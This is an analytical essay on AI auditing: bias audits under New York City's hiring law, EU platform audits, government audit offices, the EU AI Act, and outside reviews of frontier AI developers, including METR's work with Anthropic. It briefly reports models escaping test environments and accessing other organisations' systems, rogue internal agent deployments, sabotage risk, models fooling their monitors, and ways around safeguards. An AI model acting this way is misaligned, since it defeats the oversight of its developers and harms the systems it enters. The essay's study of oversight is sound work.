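By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 bias audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

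s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

if all the unknown applicants belong to it. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex had applied alongside the 100 men and 100 women. The women's selection rate could then be as low as 40/150 (27%) or as high as 90/150 (60%). Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so the published 0.8 would say little.

Where the audits disclosed enough for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the applicants whose group was unknown all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that these applicants resembled those whose group was known, the share fell to 28%.

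The law allows auditors to use "test data" in place of real applicants' records when an employer has too few of them, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores should come out about equal for every group, whatever the hiring software does, so that audit contained no evidence about the software. The rules on test data were loose enough to allow this, but a competent auditor should have known not to do it.

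An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. More than half of the audits included an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these ratios to different interpretations of which groups to include when choosing the highest rate, so the formula needed a more exact definition.

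One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the law's challenges. Their firm, Eticas, sells software for these audits.

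### Seventeen possible problems instead of one

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

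Both reviewers had the published reports, so access can't explain why their results differed. The department had a workbook for such investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding on possible violations. However, the 17 are only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully.

The department mostly relied on complaints, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Job seekers would also have had trouble complaining because they seldom know what software an employer uses.

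Wright and colleagues had written that the department was passive because the law gave it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power and rarely used it. In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting Group, one of the two most common auditors in the Gerchick sample.

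WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained staff, money and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Better enforcement could get more audits published, but it couldn't make an impact ratio more informative when most applicants are missing from it.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

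Companies have less discretion under the EU's Digital Services Act to decide whether an audit rule applies to them. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining how its recommendation algorithms work, and assessing its service's risks to society.

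The Commission's audit rules require reasonable assurance. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or gives no conclusion if the evidence is insufficient. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An accountant who found one failure with limited effects could give a qualified opinion, but the Act has no equivalent.

That rule makes a good result very hard to get. Suppose a platform has 80 duties and a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 80 is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. A platform could therefore get a negative opinion for sending some notices late or for ignoring most of the law, and readers have to read the individual conclusions to find out which.

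In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 reports contained negative conclusions. Gjorgjiev (2026) names Wikipedia as the exception. KPMG (2025) found remarks in every report. Results were similar in the second round, a year later. According to KPMG, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and 19 platforms received negative ones. KPMG treats Facebook and Instagram separately. Temu and XNXX had published no report by December 2025. On the same timetable, the third round would be due around the end of November 2026.

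Platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG counted negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of the second-round reports. Auditors can test this fairly simple duty by sampling decisions and checking the dates and wording of the notices. Platforms also struggled with their terms and conditions and with transparency reporting, which Zornetta (2026) divides into the reports themselves, the database of reasons for moderation decisions, and the staff who moderate content.

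The duty to assess risks to society is much harder to audit because the Act doesn't say how thorough an assessment has to be. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. It considers those disclosures useful because readers can at least see the benchmarks and disagree with them. But a platform that defines "diligent" for its own risk assessment has much the same advantage as an AI developer that writes the safety policy its auditor applies. Platforms may also remove confidential information before publishing the reports, so readers may not see all the evidence behind a conclusion.

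X's experience shows that a critical auditor can achieve little alone. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was harsher than other platforms' auditors and gave unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, sees as a way to avoid acting on FTI's recommendations. By elimination, X must be among the 19 platforms that received negative opinions in the second round, though BDO could still have been gentler on individual duties. Google, by contrast, appointed EY for both years. Because the platforms chose their own auditors, neither choice is strong evidence about the auditor.

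A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform must adopt them or explain why it won't. The Commission can then investigate, but KPMG attributes the 15 investigations it counted to the platforms' answers to 58 requests for information. Only three of the 15 had ended by the time of KPMG's count, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. Albert asks how seriously the Commission takes the audits. Its staff may still have found them useful as background, but outsiders would have no way to see that.

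### Public audit offices

Government auditors don't need permission or fees from the organizations they audit. Parliament or the law gives them the right to see records, and they choose what to examine.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used, from simple decision rules to machine learning. It applied a framework it had published the year before, with requirements on governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as limits on who can change the software. The framework covers ethical questions, including bias, in all four areas. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks that included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over performance.

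The police used one of the six to predict where crimes were likely, and had not checked it for bias. The office responsible for identity documents used another, developed by a supplier, to judge the quality of passport photos. The office couldn't verify for itself that the software judged photos correctly, so it might not know if the software rejected more photos of people with dark skin. Even an auditor with every legal power over a public body depends on what that body can get from its supplier. Employers in New York who lease their hiring software are in the same position, as is the hospital whose vendor builds on another company's model, so the purchase contract has to include the access an audit needs.

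The Dutch framework mainly tests whether a public body controls its risks, so the Court of Audit could reach its conclusions without rebuilding any of the nine algorithms.

The Australian National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI were "partly effective". The tax office had a process for assessing the ethics of its use of data, but had not completed the assessment for about three-quarters of the 43 AI models it was using. In control-testing terms, the control had been designed but failed in operation. The auditors could establish this from a list of models and a file of assessments, with hardly any knowledge of machine learning.

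Some governments have no list of the AI systems they use. In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on AI at state agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024 according to Government Technology. More than a year after issuing an AI policy, the state's technology office had no inventory of the systems that agencies used. The policy also left agencies to decide for themselves what responsible use meant (Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025)). This leaves an auditor with no full list to sample from and no common criteria to apply. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, which reached a record length in March 2026. But a Comptroller's report, covered by City & State (2026) in August, criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

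In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used and counted 433 systems. About 5% of these were in the public register of algorithms, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The organisations reported the systems themselves, so the true number could be higher.

### A prototype for auditing any AI system

The Dutch and Australian auditors work for public institutions that have their own methods. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to design a method that any outside assessor could use on any AI system. They use "assurance" to mean a broader and more constructive service than an audit, in which the assessor returns throughout development and helps fix problems. That help would also create a self-review threat.

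The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the leaders who wanted the system to the people it affects. A chart shows which stages of the work each role is responsible for, and the assessor interviews each person mainly about those. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents. A grid then sets out what poor and good practice look like at each stage, and the assessor rates both the process and its outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Finally, the whole system receives one of four grades:

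1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but the system fell short of baseline expectations.
3. The system met the baseline, but without evidence of best practice.
4. The system met best practice.

Making inadequate access a grade of its own is a good idea, since a reader can't mistake it for a pass.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private company had built and already shut down. They interviewed four people who had worked on it. The second was still being tested and was meant to help a public agency allocate housing. For that one, they interviewed seven people.

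The interviews revealed problems that no test of a model would have found. A company leader said the document tool existed because the firm was eager to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. In one of the two projects, the developers had not properly consulted the staff who were meant to use the tool, and it was never deployed. A future user of the housing tool wanted to know how it would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so some early decisions were hard to reconstruct. Kim and colleagues conclude that an outside assessment is most valuable before development begins, and these cases support that conclusion.

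The trial was much weaker as a test of the method. Kim and colleagues didn't collect information on outcomes, such as the data, the recorded performance or the documentation, so they tested only the interview half. By the method's own scale, an assessor with that evidence should probably award the first grade. They also drafted the grid partly from interviews about the document tool and then applied it to the same tool, so it is less surprising that the grid fitted. They interviewed no housing applicants about the housing tool. Two outside experts, both from large financial companies, thought the method sound and easy to use, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation without trying it.

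No two assessors graded the same system, so nobody knows whether they would agree. The baseline comes partly from the researchers' own experience, and phrases in the grid such as "some room for improvement" leave a lot to judgement. An experiment in which several teams separately graded one system would test the grid directly and cost little compared with the multi-year study that Kim and colleagues say is needed.

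### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make many more companies assess their systems, but most won't need an outsider. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and before selling one, the company that developed it has to carry out a conformity assessment. The route depends on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
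| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise generally a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

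The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. EU legislators postponed them in 2026, largely because the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow weren't ready.

A developer that assesses itself checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design and planned monitoring of the AI system match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and must keep the documents for ten years. An outside assessor, called a notified body, would examine the quality management system and documentation. It could ask for more tests and, if nothing else would settle the question, for access to the trained model.

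The developer of a hiring tool will therefore have to address data quality, accuracy, human oversight and security, whereas a New York auditor calculates one set of ratios. The developer also has access to its own model, which New York's auditors lack. New York requires the auditor to be independent, but no independent person has to check this developer's work before the tool goes on sale.

Self-assessment can be reasonable where the criteria are exact and someone competent checks a sample afterwards. The Act leaves that check to national authorities, which can demand the documents and, in some cases, the source code. Their staff will need to find the faults in a well-presented file, which New York's department apparently couldn't do with 32 short public reports. The postponement gives the authorities until December 2027 to hire and train people, and gives the standards bodies the same time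 to decide what counts as a pass.

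## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Most companies under the EU's high-risk rules will check their own work, but six of the largest AI companies have promised to allow outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

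### The White House accord

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
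2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large companies already organise their financial reporting in much this way. The wording on hacking is a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

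The accord is voluntary. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this.

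On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

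The auditor's task also seems to have changed. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors models from day to day becomes one of the controls, and would face a self-review threat when assessing whether they work.

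### An auditor before there are standards

A company that hires its auditor on 31 December may not have criteria for assessing its new controls until a month later. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor could not responsibly agree in December to give an opinion on controls that have no criteria yet.

The auditor could still do useful work in January. Most of the signatories had published safety policies before the accord, and an auditor could examine whether a company followed its policy in 2026. The auditor could also list all the company's models, including internal ones, and test whether they try to escape from a sealed environment. If the company wants specific facts checked without an opinion, the auditor could perform agreed-upon procedures. The auditor should not help write the new standards, even if the company wants help because it has four weeks to finish them.

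Even after 31 January, the auditor will need several months of releases to test whether the new controls work. A developer that makes 40 releases a year makes three or four in a month. If the auditor checked four and found a proper review for each, the auditor could conclude from the sampling formula for controls, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 53%. Twenty clean reviews over six months would lower that limit to 14%. An auditor could judge the design of the new controls in February, but a useful opinion on their operation is unlikely before the summer. The board committees that meet in January will therefore probably have to review compliance without an auditor's opinion on the new controls.

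### Who counts as an auditor

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cites its pledge under the accord and names three outside assessors. It has started giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access", and is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic calls all three "evaluators", which the accord's wording allows. The Reuters report on the December meeting, published in The Jerusalem Post, does not name an auditor for any company.

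Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods and independent review of assessors' work. These rules would probably bring Schellman business, but the objection is correct, because a developer could hire a friendly consultant for a week and truthfully say it had complied.

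The best-known official comments on the accord were made before Desai's article, so they are not responses to it. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned". The December commitments did not resolve the issue either, since they set a date for hiring an auditor but no qualifications for one.

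The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could include a definition of an auditor. Anthropic has also published a partial definition, under which evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But each company can still choose its own definition, so even the company with the weakest one can advertise an "independent audit".

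### METR's reviews of companies' risk reports

METR's work shows how much an outside assessor can learn when a developer cooperates, and how much that depends on the terms of cooperation. METR first reviewed Anthropic's arguments in a 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the work it is given. Anthropic provided the unredacted text, a draft review by an internal team, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR (2026) carried out a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

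These reviews resemble attestation because METR looks for flaws in a claim the company makes. In May, METR (2026) found serious flaws in Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that people are bad at answering such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

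METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own later tests of the model. Reporting only that METR "agreed" would leave out that Anthropic reached the right answer without adequate support. The conclusions in Anthropic's next report could be wrong if their support is equally weak.

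METR published both its review of the original report and an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Other assessors should do the same, because publishing both shows what the company changed after criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of an earlier report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold information.

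A review can also be very narrow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from a single internal document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. The veto still matters, because if Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have known about it.

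### Four developers in one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed the risks from AI that developers use internally, without relying on a company's own argument. One concern was a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

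METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises one finding from the pilot, that it would be very hard for the models of the time to disable or fool the systems that monitored them. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so this finding may no longer hold. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

According to METR, the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. They could also redact material, and any of them could withdraw silently. The option to withdraw probably made it easier to get four competitors to take part. But readers of a future report will not know whether a missing company declined at the start or left when the findings became uncomfortable.

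### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October goes further, with six METR employees working in its offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

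A METR assessment published three weeks later shows how much the power to redact can matter. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with its researchers, but it could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

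Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main statistical analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors speed up. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish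 accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

A financial auditor's evidence is also mostly secret, but the auditor follows public standards, and a regulator can inspect the files afterwards. No one fills the regulator's role for METR, and the proposed "auditor of auditors" does not exist yet. Until it does, a company should at least let a second outside specialist read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supports it.

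According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speed-up from AI was less than double, but in the private version of the report it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public claim was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, no auditor could have established whether the true figure was above or below two.

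METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

### Is METR independent enough?

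*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no powers that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accounting firm would have to treat this as a familiarity threat. METR has also received access to models and tokens from companies it worked with, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

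Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, and giving up the veto answers part of the criticism. METR's review in May is also some evidence that its staff will criticise Anthropic in public. But the arrangement still rests on Anthropic's own commitment. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Six people can also examine only a few questions well, which is not enough to vouch for a whole company.

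### Tests before release

Government institutes and private evaluators have mostly tested models, often shortly before release. METR had a few weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about the model's training. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person a little over two hours, and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk of the kinds METR had examined. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR has since also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

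Government testers have found faults that a company could fix quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had discovered two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The UK's AISI, which had access to versions of the models without some of the usual safeguards, sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its biological safeguards. This account comes from OpenAI, and the company had little reason to publicise problems it couldn't fix.

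AISI has continued to test models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, before release. These tests are among the best evidence available on dangerous capabilities, but they cover only particular versions and a few kinds of harm, and they don't show whether the developer reviews every release.

### Reviews of whether a company follows its own policy

METR's reviews mostly assess whether a company's argument about risk is sound. A compliance review checks whether the company did what its published safety policy requires. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an "adequacy review", which examines whether the policy is good enough. When they wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. METR's view on the early warning threshold is close to a compliance review,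 because a threshold in a policy has little effect if the company can cross it without noticing.

Homewood and colleagues set out six decisions and three packages of answers to them:

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also daily communications, walkthroughs, system logs and tests of models |
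| Measure of compliance | The policy as written | A short set of specific controls | A full set of specific controls |
| Disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key outsiders | A summary report, with private details for key outsiders |
| Response to failures | No delay to the company's plans | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
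| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Few people are skilled in both AI and compliance reviews, which limits the choice of reviewer. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four firms low on AI expertise and high on compliance reviews, and rate evaluation firms such as METR the other way round. A joint team covers both but complicates contracts and blurs responsibility. Homewood and colleagues also consider law firms, which are good at interviews and can sometimes keep findings legally privileged. Privilege protects the company, but it can withhold findings from the outsiders the review is meant to reassure.

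Specific controls make a vague commitment testable. For example, if a policy promises that a model's safety case will stay accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues suggest checking whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, reviews the threats every quarter, and meets to discuss the safety case after each release. An auditor can answer yes or no to each. Homewood and colleagues also describe a maturity scale with five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized", which suits complicated processes but takes a lot of resources to set up and leaves more to judgement.

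The minimalist package would give outsiders almost no assurance. An accountant with little knowledge of AI would read board minutes and grade ambiguous commitments. The company could then announce that a review had taken place and launch its next model on schedule, whatever the accountant found. The accord does not clearly rule this out. A company that wants a cheap first step would do better to limit the scope to perhaps five specific controls and publish the results.

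### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose their use of outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though they could apparently comply by reporting no involvement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

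New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, required a yearly third-party audit, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The version they passed would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The governor signed it that December on condition of amendments that largely rewrote it to follow California's approach. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to describe their use of outside assessors but does not require an audit.

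Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. They don't need external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, they must take the absence of evaluators into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories include any evaluators' reports in what they send to the EU's AI Office, or explain why there are none.

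These evaluators test the model, but the signatory can assess for itself whether it followed its own safety framework. The code therefore does not require the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe. The European Commission can also evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do it. The developer would not appoint these experts, which is an advantage over every voluntary arrangement so far.

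California's certified verifiers under SB 813 are at least a year away, so for now a developer in California or New York that promises an outside audit is doing more than SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires.

### Employees who talk to assessors

Outside assessors depend on employees who are willing to speak, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that willingness less certain. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

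The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

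Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A developer needs rules on confidential information, and a researcher with good reasons for talking to an evaluator could still break them. But other employees may remember only that three colleagues lost their jobs and that contact with METR was part of the dispute. Homewood and colleagues had warned in 2025 that staff might withhold information from reviewers because they feared retaliation or were unsure what their confidentiality agreements allowed. SB 53 may not help such staff much, because its whistleblower rules cover reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators.

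Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, private interviews and a clear explanation of what employees may say. An auditor should also get the company to agree in the contract that any employee may answer the auditor's questions without a manager or lawyer present. The auditor can later ask for a list of everyone who spoke to outside assessors in the past year, and find out which of them have since left the company and why.
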